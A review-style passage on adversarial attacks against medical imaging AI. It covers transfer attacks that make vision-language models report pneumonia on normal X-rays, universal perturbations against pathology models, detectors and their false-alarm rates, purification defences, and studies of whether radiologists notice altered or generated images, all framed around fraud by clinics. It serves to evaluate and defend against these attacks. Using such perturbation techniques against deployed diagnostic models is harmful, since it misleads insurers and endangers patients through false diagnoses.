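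The researchers started with 100 chest X-rays that the system had classified as normal. They computed perturbations on medical image-text models and one general-purpose CLIP model, and tested three retrievers with different designs and training data from the surrogates. The table gives the share of altered X-rays for which LLaVA-Med, a medical version of LLaVA, reported pneumonia:

| Budget | PMC-CLIP | MONET | BiomedCLIP |
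|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98% | 14% | 48% |
| 4/255 | 95% | 35% | 53% |
| 8/255 | 98% | 63% | 66% |
| 16/255 | 98% | 57% | 76% |
| 32/255 | 99% | 87% | 93% |

This is better evidence than the GPT-4.1 test because the system had classified every unaltered X-ray as normal. A language model judged the answers here too, but it only had to decide whether a report described disease, and it agreed with medically trained reviewers on 96.6% of 500 reports. The errors also make healthy patients appear ill, which is what a fraudulent clinic would want.

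The results for MONET and BiomedCLIP look like real transfer, because the success rate mostly rises with the budget. The PMC-CLIP results are harder to interpret, because the rate was already 98% at the smallest budget and two older attacks that rarely worked on MONET did almost as well. Shang and colleagues suggest that PMC-CLIP is less robust. It could be so unstable that random noise would have much the same effect, but the paper includes no test with noise.

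When the researchers removed CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on everyday images, from the surrogates, success rates at 8/255 fell by only 1 to 7 percentage points. With 100 X-rays per test, chance could explain any one of these differences, although all six were decreases. CLIP probably helped a little, but the attacks succeeded mostly because of the medical surrogates.

Two other studies attack medical vision-language models but don't measure transfer between models. In *SPARTA*, Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) looked for perturbations that keep working when the user asks a different question. Their average success rate on three medical models was 67%, against 62% for an earlier method. This transfer between questions matters to an attacker who doesn't know what the user will ask. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* describes a query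 attack, which needs the target's scores for possible next words.

### Protecting an encoder that many systems share

A hospital that builds on a frozen encoder can't easily make it more robust. Adversarial training would change the encoder's features, so the hospital would have to retrain everything that depends on them. *Dithering Defense* (2026) notes that adversarially training the frozen SigLIP encoder in PaliGemma, a vision-language model, would mean retraining the whole model.

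The paper proposes dithering the image before the encoder receives it. Dithering reduces the number of brightness levels and passes each pixel's rounding error to its neighbours, which preserves the average brightness of each area but disturbs the exact pattern of small changes. The tests used DINOv2 and PaliGemma on everyday images. In medicine, a developer would also have to check that dithering didn't hide small or faint signs of disease.

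Shang and colleagues tested four other ways of processing the image, including random resizing and a generative model meant to remove the perturbation. Their attack still succeeded on 39% to 57% of X-rays. Ghosh and colleagues report that simple defences reduced MedFocusLeak's score from 0.75 to about 0.51 on Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.68 to about 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision. These measures help but leave much of the effect, and the figures might be higher if the attacker designed the perturbation with the defence in mind.

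The encoder's developer is better placed to fix the problem, since one robust encoder would benefit every classifier built on it. Wang and colleagues suggest making the encoder robust by adding their patterns to the training images. They didn't test this, and similar retraining did little for the skin classifier that Hirano and colleagues studied.

### Which of these models are still current?

Newer models have superseded GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5.4 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash in their experiments on everyday images. The medical tests above don't cover the newer versions, so the commercial models' scores are for products that a developer starting today would probably not choose. A newer model may have a different encoder, which could make a CLIP surrogate more or less useful.

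The pathology results may stay relevant for longer. Wang and colleagues tested Virchow and H-optimus-0 as well as their successors, Virchow2 and H-optimus-1. A hospital also has good reason to keep an old encoder, because a new one would produce different features, so the hospital would have to retrain and recheck every classifier that uses them.

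## Can software detect perturbed medical images?

In published tests, software detects most perturbations computed on the classifier it protects. Researchers have rarely tested it on perturbations computed on another model. The software also raises false alarms, which would far outnumber real attacks if attacks are rare.

### What a detector measures

A detector uses the classifier's features, which are a list of 128 numbers in the networks that Ma and colleagues trained. Clean photographs of healthy eyes tend to produce lists similar to one another, as do clean photographs of diseased eyes. The detector compares a new image's features with those of clean images and outputs a suspicion score. The hospital chooses the score above which it rejects the image or sends it to a person.

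Ma and colleagues tested four detectors. The first uses kernel density, which measures how many clean images have similar features:

$$\mathrm{KD}(x) = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{x' \in X_k} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z(x) - z(x')\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $z(x)$ is the feature list of image $x$, and $X_k$ is the set of clean training images in the class the classifier chose for $x$. Each of these clean images adds nearly 1 to the sum if its features are close to those of $x$ and nearly 0 if they are far away, and $\sigma$ sets what counts as close. A low density suggests that $x$ may have been perturbed.

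The second detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how an image's nearest neighbours are spread around it. If $r_1$ to $r_n$ are the distances to the $n$ nearest neighbours, from closest to furthest, then

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{r_i}{r_n}\right)^{-1}.$$

Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give a value of about 1.4, while neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give about 7.1. The detector computes this value at every layer of the network and learns which values are typical of perturbed images.

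The other two detectors learn from the features directly. One is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The other is a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between clean and perturbed images using features rounded to coarse levels.

### Near-perfect scores on white-box attacks

Ma and colleagues perturbed images that their retinal, chest and skin classifiers had labelled correctly. They trained the detectors on about 80% of the images and tested them on the rest. Besides FGSM and PGD they used BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps, and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which works on the gap between the scores of the right and wrong answers. The AUC here is the chance that a detector gives a random perturbed image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one:

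| Images | Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | Kernel density | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retina | LID | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Retina | Deep features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retina | Rounded features | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chest X-ray | Kernel density | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Chest X-ray | LID | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-ray | Deep features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
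| Chest X-ray | Rounded features | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Skin | Kernel density | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Skin | LID | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Skin | Deep features | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Skin | Rounded features | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Kernel density and deep features did extremely well throughout. The skin results are the least certain, because that test set had only 107 images.

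A hospital can't know which attack to train its detector on, so Ma and colleagues trained detectors on FGSM or PGD alone and tested them on the other attacks. The detectors scored 1.00 every time, but they had been trained on the clean versions and other perturbed versions of the same images, which probably helped. On skin images, a detector trained on PGD scored 1.00 against FGSM, slightly better than the 0.99 for a detector trained on FGSM and tested against it on new images.

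Li, Pan and Zhu (2020), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, argue that detectors like these are limited to kinds of attack they have seen before. Their detector learns only from clean images, here OCT scans of the retina, and rejects scans with unusual features. It helped an ordinarily trained classifier only slightly. On 1,000 clean scans and a PGD-perturbed copy of each, it reduced mistakes from 965 to 892, counting clean scans it wrongly rejected. It helped more alongside a form of adversarial training, cutting mistakes from 912 to 450 under an attack twice as strong.

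### Easy to fool and easy to catch

Ma and colleagues also found that medical classifiers were unusually easy to fool. This is compatible with their detection results because the classifier and the detector use the features differently. The classifier uses them to determine which side of a boundary an image falls on, while the detector checks whether they resemble those of any clean image.

Suppose one of a classifier's internal features lies between -2 and -1 for images of healthy eyes and between 1 and 2 for images of diseased ones. An attack that raises the feature to 9 for a healthy eye makes the classifier label the image diseased with high confidence, but no clean image has that value. If a network's features respond strongly to tiny changes in an image, attacks on it will be both effective and easy to detect.

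Perturbations may be easier to detect in medical images because these images are so alike, with standard exposures and, as Li and colleagues point out, heavily overlapping backgrounds. The features of clean images therefore form tight groups, and a small perturbation can move an image well outside its group.

Ma and colleagues add an explanation based on the network's attention. In their example of a cat photograph, the attack moved attention from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In the medical examples, it moved attention from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. Clean medical images also activated only a small part of a deep layer, so activity elsewhere in that layer stood out.

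This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly example images and plots of the features. The claim that photographs are harder to protect is also uncertain. Ma and colleagues say such detectors often score below 0.80 on photographs for some attacks, but they took those scores from earlier papers, as they did for the fragility comparison.

### Other budgets, surrogates and scanners

Ma and colleagues tested their detectors only on perturbations from white-box attacks. The detectors "transferred" from one attack method to another, but the target model stayed the same.

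Small perturbations are harder to detect. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, tested five detectors on cancer scans, using equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. With a PGD budget of 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about one grey level, a ResNet-50 that examined the images directly correctly identified 100% of CT and mammogram images and 90.0% of MRI images as clean or perturbed. A random forest was right for 90.6% of CT images, 67.1% of mammograms and 86.9% of MRI images. Its features came from a separate network instead of the classifier under attack, which may be why it did worse than the random forest that Ma and colleagues tested.

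Joel and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that perturbations too small to detect also do less damage. Their MRI results are less reassuring, because the same PGD attack made the MRI classifier almost always wrong, and even the best detector at that budget, a logistic regression, misclassified about 6% of images. They used only white-box attacks and recommend testing others.

In *Medical Aegis*, Yao, He and Zhou (2021) report one of the few tests of a detector against a transfer attack. Their detector compresses the image as a JPEG, then examines features from early and late layers of the classifier. They computed perturbations on a VGG-16 surrogate and used them against ResNet-50 classifiers of retinal photographs and chest X-rays. The detector's AUC was 1.00 on both image types, and about 0.98 without the compression.

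This is encouraging, but the budget was 16/256, or about 16 grey levels if intensities run from 0 to 1. That is roughly six times the budget in most of the transfer experiments by Bortsova and colleagues. The scores also don't show how many of these images fooled the target model. A weaker transferred perturbation would change the target's features less and would often fail to change the diagnosis, in which case missing it would do no harm. But a small perturbation is enough to change the diagnosis of a borderline mole, and the image's features might still look normal afterwards. A detector could therefore be least reliable on the images most useful to a fraudulent clinic.

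None of these studies trained a detector on one hospital's images and tested it on another's. Ma and colleagues used retinal photographs taken under varied imaging conditions, but their training and test images came from the same collection. Clean images from a new scanner could also look unusual, and a detector trained without images from that scanner might flag them all.

The main objection to detectors is that they do much worse against an attacker who plans for them. Yao and colleagues found this with four older designs, although their own system remained effective in their tests.

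### What would a 3% false-alarm rate mean?

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) reports how often its method flags clean images, which a hospital can't learn from an AUC. The method needs no trained detector. The software adds faint random noise to the image and runs the classifier again. The noise barely changes the score of a clean image, but it disrupts the carefully arranged perturbation in an attacked one, so that image's score tends to move back toward its original value. The software repeats this eight times and flags the image if the median change is large.

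The tests covered two convolutional networks and a vision transformer on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs. The perturbations were white-box and, for three of the four attacks, at most 0.01. On average, the method caught 94.8% of the perturbed images and flagged 3.0% of the clean ones. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs with a ResNet.

These averages leave out failed attacks and images that the classifier had already mislabelled. The iterative attacks also stopped as soon as the label changed, so the results may not apply to PGD run for a fixed number of steps. In a separate test on 624 chest X-rays that included failed attacks, the method flagged 86.1% of attacked images and again 3.0% of clean ones. On the 429 X-rays for which the classifier's score was closest to the right answer, it flagged 98.0% of attacked images and 1.8% of clean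 ones. A hospital couldn't select images this way because it doesn't know the right answer in advance.

Suppose a hospital runs 100,000 images a year through a detector with the average rates, and that 1 image in 10,000 is perturbed. (Nobody knows the real rate, and it may be zero.) The detector would catch 9 or 10 of the 10 perturbed images, but it would also flag about 3,000 of the 99,990 clean ones. The share of alarms that are real would be

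$$\frac{10 \times 0.948}{10 \times 0.948 + 99{,}990 \times 0.030} \approx 0.3\%.$$

Staff would get about 12 false alarms every working day, and about one alarm in 300 would be a real attack. They would probably soon stop taking the alarms seriously. At the 10% false-alarm rate that Yao and colleagues used for some of their comparisons, there would be about 10,000 false alarms a year.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000. The published tests are too small to establish a rate that low. Even if a detector flagged none of the 2,129 clean photographs in Ma and colleagues' retinal test set, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). In this example, that would mean 140 false alarms a year for 10 attacks.

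The same detector would be much more useful to an insurer investigating a clinic it already suspects. If 10 of the clinic's 100 photographs were perturbed, the detector would flag 9 or 10 of them and about 3 of the clean ones, so more than three-quarters of the alarms would be correct. The insurer would first need to check the false-alarm rate on clean photographs from the same kind of camera.

### Removing the perturbation instead

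Purification tries to remove a perturbation before the classifier uses the image. It can treat every image, so it doesn't need to detect which ones are perturbed. Diffusion purification adds random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses a generative model to remove the noise step by step.

Choosing how much noise to add is a difficult compromise. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, say that existing versions of purification are impractically slow and protect poorly because they use too little noise. But Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, argue that spreading noise evenly over an image damages its normal pixels and can cause wrong predictions, so they add more noise only where the classifier focuses. On a scan, that area may contain the lesion, so purification, like dithering, could hide signs of disease.

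Neither of those papers is about medicine, but *A state-of-the-art review of diffusion model applications* describes a purifier for skin-cancer images. It cleans each image at several sizes and combines the results to preserve structure. It reportedly outperformed other defences.

Fime and colleagues tested two defences on their federated medical models built on CLIP. CLIPure purifies the features instead of the pixels, moving them towards those of clean images. Test-time counterattack (TTC) adds a second perturbation meant to undo the first. The table gives accuracy under white-box PGD with a budget of 0.03, for the models trained with ordinary federated averaging:

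| Images | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, TTC | Attack, CLIPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs on CT | 90.1% | 64.4% | 20.0% | 63.3% |
| Bowel tissue | 84.7% | 20.3% | 26.4% | 24.6% |
| Kidney cells | 59.0% | 0.4% | 32.1% | 0.4% |

Fime and colleagues conclude that both defences help and that CLIPure is the more consistent. In this comparison, any gains are small except for TTC's on kidney cells, and TTC did far more harm than good on the CT images. The kidney-cell gain is doubtful because accuracy was exactly 32.07% under every attack at every strength, which suggests that the defended model gave every image the same label.

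A simpler filter did better against the universal pattern for pathology models. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* reports that smoothing each tile largely restored accuracy, including on models the attacker had never seen. The paper calls the blur clinically unacceptable. A hospital could avoid part of that problem by smoothing only the copy the model receives, so the pathologist would still see the sharp slide. The model would still lose fine detail, and the filter fails against an attacker who expects it.

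## Do radiologists and pathologists notice altered images?

Radiologists often fail to notice when software has added tumours to scans or erased them, even when they know that some of the scans are fake. It is much less certain whether doctors notice adversarial perturbations, because very few have been tested on them.

A doctor can fail to notice an alteration and still make the right diagnosis. An adversarial perturbation doesn't change the anatomy shown, so a dermatologist who overlooks faint noise on a photograph of a harmless mole still sees a harmless mole. But if software has added a tumour to a CT scan, a radiologist who overlooks the change will probably diagnose cancer. A good study therefore has doctors judge both whether an image looks altered and what it shows.

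### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) altered mammograms with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other, one that produces images and one that learns to distinguish them from real ones. The researchers trained theirs to make healthy breasts look cancerous and cancerous breasts look healthy.

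They then gave the altered images to a classifier that had an AUC of 0.82 on real mammograms. It had classified 363 of the original mammograms correctly, and the alterations reversed its output on 251 of them (69.1%). Erasing a cancer reversed the output on 42 of 44 images, and adding one did so on 209 of 319. Saying that this fooled the classifier is a little misleading, because a model that reports cancer in a convincing picture of cancer has classified the picture correctly.

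Five breast radiologists labelled 436 mammograms, half of them altered, as real, not real or unsure. They then trained on 100 real mammograms, each shown beside its altered copy and an image of the difference between the two. After this training, they labelled 440 new mammograms.

| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Altered images identified, before and after training | Real images identified, before and after training |
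|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

On average, the readers identified 46% of the altered images before training and 49% after it, while their score on real images fell from 83% to 78%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that training helped everyone except the least experienced reader, with little or no downside. The table clearly supports this only for reader 3. Reader 2 caught more altered images after training by labeling more images as altered overall, including half of the real mammograms.

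The radiologists saw images shrunk to roughly half their original width or less, and they didn't make a diagnosis. The study therefore can't show how many patients they would have misdiagnosed.

### CT scans with tumours added or removed

Mirsky and colleagues, who also tested a hospital's network, did ask for diagnoses. Three radiologists read 80 complete lung scans without knowing that software had added tumours to 30 of them and erased tumours from another 30. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of their 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of their 90 readings of scans with erased ones. On the untouched scans, 59 of their 60 readings were right. (The paper's summary gives success rates of 99.2% and 95.8%. The first includes an AI model's readings, and the second is higher than the counts in the paper's own table.)

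Only one of the three radiologists noticed anything odd, which was noise where the software had erased a tumour. All three agreed that about a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

The researchers then explained the attack and gave the radiologists 20 more scans, half of them altered. The attack's success rate fell to 70% for added tumours but was still 90% for erased ones. The radiologists also mistook some real tumours for fakes, and had little confidence in their answers. These percentages are rough because there were only five scans of each type.

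Cruder editing was easy to spot. When the researchers pasted ready-made tumours into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fake, but also called three of ten real scans fake.

### X-rays from image generators

A forger no longer needs to train a GAN to make fake X-rays, because ChatGPT can generate them. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a 2026 study led by Mickael Tordjman in which 17 radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them AI-generated. Before the radiologists knew the study's purpose, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual about the images made with ChatGPT. Only seven of the 17 (41%) spontaneously identified AI-generated images.

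Once the radiologists knew that some X-rays were fake, they correctly sorted an average of 75% as real or fake. Individual scores on the ChatGPT images ranged from 58% to 92% and did not correlate with years of experience, though specialists in bones and joints did better. Tordjman says that fakes often look too perfect, with overly smooth bones and unnaturally straight spines. According to JUCM, an urgent-care journal, the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both fake and real X-rays, so the fakes evidently showed the intended conditions clearly enough to diagnose.

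*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer generators from OpenAI and Google. Four radiologists judged 1,600 chest X-rays one at a time. They recognised 56.1% of the fakes made from a text description alone, but only 34.0% of those made by adding disease to a real X-ray of a healthy person. They also mistook 7.6% of the genuine X-rays for fakes.

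An insurance reviewer would probably catch fewer fakes than these radiologists did, because the radiologists knew they were looking for fakes and four-fifths of the images were fake. But the radiologists saw cropped JPEGs instead of the original files, which may have hidden some clues.

The radiologists did better when they saw a missed fake beside a real X-ray and had to choose between them. They chose correctly 79% of the time for one generator and 84% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing.

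These results don't carry over to perturbations. A generated tumour misleads radiologists because it looks like anatomy, and they can detect it when some of the anatomy looks slightly wrong. A perturbation adds no false anatomy, so there is no false tumour to diagnose and no unnatural bone to notice. Radiologists could only notice faint noise, and these studies didn't test whether they do.

### Who has looked at perturbed images?

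| Study | Who looked | What they saw | Budget | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foote and colleagues | One pathologist | 20 tumour tiles and their perturbed copies | Not stated for these tiles | Diagnosis |
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues | One doctor | Three kidney tiles, each at 50 strengths | 0 to 0.5, scale not stated | Whether noise was visible |
| Bortsova and colleagues | The paper's own first authors | A sample of X-rays, retinal photographs and lymph-node patches, beside the originals | 1.3 to 7.7 grey levels | How subtle the noise looked |

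The papers don't describe the screens used in these tests or for the ratings that Ghosh and colleagues collected from medical interns, and they don't report whether anyone could zoom in or adjust the contrast. Those details matter most for X-rays, where narrowing the contrast window makes noise easier to see.

The pathologist's diagnoses were no worse on perturbed tiles than on the originals, as expected if the anatomy hasn't changed. But with only 20 tiles, the test could easily have missed an effect on one diagnosis in ten. All the tiles contained tumour, so the test also couldn't show whether a perturbation makes healthy tissue look cancerous to a pathologist.

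The kidney study's detection thresholds, 0.13 and 0.19, come from a curve fitted to the doctor's answers. Detection becomes gradually more likely as the noise gets stronger, so someone might sometimes see noise below these thresholds too.

Bortsova and colleagues give the only direct comparison between types of image. They found perturbations easier to see on chest X-rays than on retinal photographs or lymph-node patches, and suggest that differences in colour, uniformity, contrast and resolution are responsible. This is plausible, since X-rays have large smooth areas where noise stands out, while tissue has fine detail that hides it. They acknowledge that they judged visibility by eye, and recommend a blinded study with medical experts.

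Other papers present their authors' impressions as a finding. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that visual inspection "confirmed" that perturbations of chest X-rays were invisible at a budget of 0.021. That is about 5.4 grey levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1, or 2.7 if they run from -1 to 1. Both are larger than the 2.55-grey-level perturbations that Bortsova and colleagues could see on X-rays.

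*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes a pattern of up to 20 grey levels as visually imperceptible, but reports that it caused "clear visual perturbations" on slides from another collection.

### What a similarity score can show

Some researchers use the structural similarity index (SSIM) instead of human readers. Software compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images in small windows and averages the results. Identical images score 1. If the added noise is unrelated to the image and leaves its average brightness unchanged, the score for one window is roughly

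$$\text{SSIM} \approx \frac{2\sigma^2 + C}{2\sigma^2 + s^2 + C}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the original pixels in the window, $s^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $C$ is a constant, usually about 58.5 for images with 256 grey levels. If every pixel moves up or down by 2.55 grey levels, $s^2$ is 6.5, and the score is 0.92 in a smooth area where $\sigma^2$ is 10 and 0.99 in a detailed area where $\sigma^2$ is 400. Unlike a perturbation budget, SSIM therefore reflects that the same noise stands out more on a smooth background.

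It can also rank attacks on the same images. Bortsova and colleagues found that FGSM scored lower than PGD at the same perturbation budget on all three types of image, so attacks with equal budgets may not be equally visible.

SSIM can't establish that a change is invisible because, as Bortsova and colleagues point out, there is no accepted threshold. *VSF-Med* (2025) sets one at 0.85 but requires altered images to score at or below it "to ensure human imperceptibility". As written, the rule is backwards, since a lower score means a bigger difference. Its alterations also include 5 to 20 arrows drawn on the image, which any radiologist would see.

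The average score can also stay high when a small change alters the diagnosis. For example, a tumour that covers 1% of a scan affects few of the windows.

A low SSIM score doesn't mean a doctor will notice the changes, either. In the study by Wang and colleagues, one generator turned healthy X-rays into fakes with an average SSIM of only 0.68 relative to the originals, yet the radiologists missed about 70% of them. SSIM compares an image with its original, which a doctor in a clinic doesn't have.

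### A better test

Researchers could adapt existing study designs to test perturbations properly. In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, ten radiologists diagnosed the same 720 mammography exams, and each radiologist saw a given exam with a different degree of blur. Replacing the blur with perturbations of several strengths would show whether any of them changes a diagnosis.

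In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), two trainee doctors viewed 128 images in random order and judged both whether each looked edited and whether it showed a particular finding. Software had erased the lesion from a quarter of the images and altered an unrelated area in another quarter. Similarly, in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN* (2018), three radiologists rated 60 mammograms both for the likelihood of cancer and for whether a computer had modified them.

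For perturbations, the unrelated edits could be shuffled noise of the same strength. The readers should see full-size images in their usual software, without the originals.

### When does a human reader help?

A doctor can stop an attack without seeing the perturbation. Zhou and colleagues argue that experts may easily catch this kind of attack because the model's answer doesn't match the image. A dermatologist who sees an ordinary mole labelled melanoma has a reason to overrule the model. This works only if a doctor looks at the image, forms an independent opinion and has the authority to act on it.

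The protection is strongest when the AI reads the image after the radiologist. If the radiologist has already written "no pneumonia" and the model then reports pneumonia, the disagreement is visible. The patient is fairly safe, but the attack may go undiscovered because it looks like an ordinary mistake. Even without an attack, the retinal network that Gulshan and colleagues built wrongly flagged 66 of every 1,000 healthy eyes at its more sensitive threshold, and a perturbed photograph would look like another false positive.

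Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues note that a pathologist can check a model's cancer diagnosis against the slide, but not its prediction of whether a patient will respond to treatment.

If the doctor reads every image but sees the AI's answer first, that answer may influence the diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues say that researchers still need to measure how altered images affect radiologists' own diagnoses. If the AI decides which images the doctor sees, the doctor can correct only its false referrals. In eye screening, for example, a doctor will examine a healthy eye that the AI wrongly referred, but nobody will look at a diseased eye that it wrongly cleared until the next screening.

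Insurers that approve some claims automatically have the same gap, because a successful attack keeps the photograph away from the human reviewer.

When the AI reads alone, no doctor is there to disagree with it. Joel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that US regulators had already approved imaging systems for diagnosis without a clinician's input. An operator could still have a doctor re-read a random sample. If the doctor re-reads a share $q$ of the images and recognises every wrong answer, the chance of catching at least one of $n$ successful attacks is

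$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

With a 5% sample, a clinic that gets 12 altered photographs past an insurer's model has a 46% chance of being caught at least once, and one that gets 60 past it has a 95% chance. A clinic is less likely to be caught if it alters only photographs of borderline moles, on which specialists disagree.
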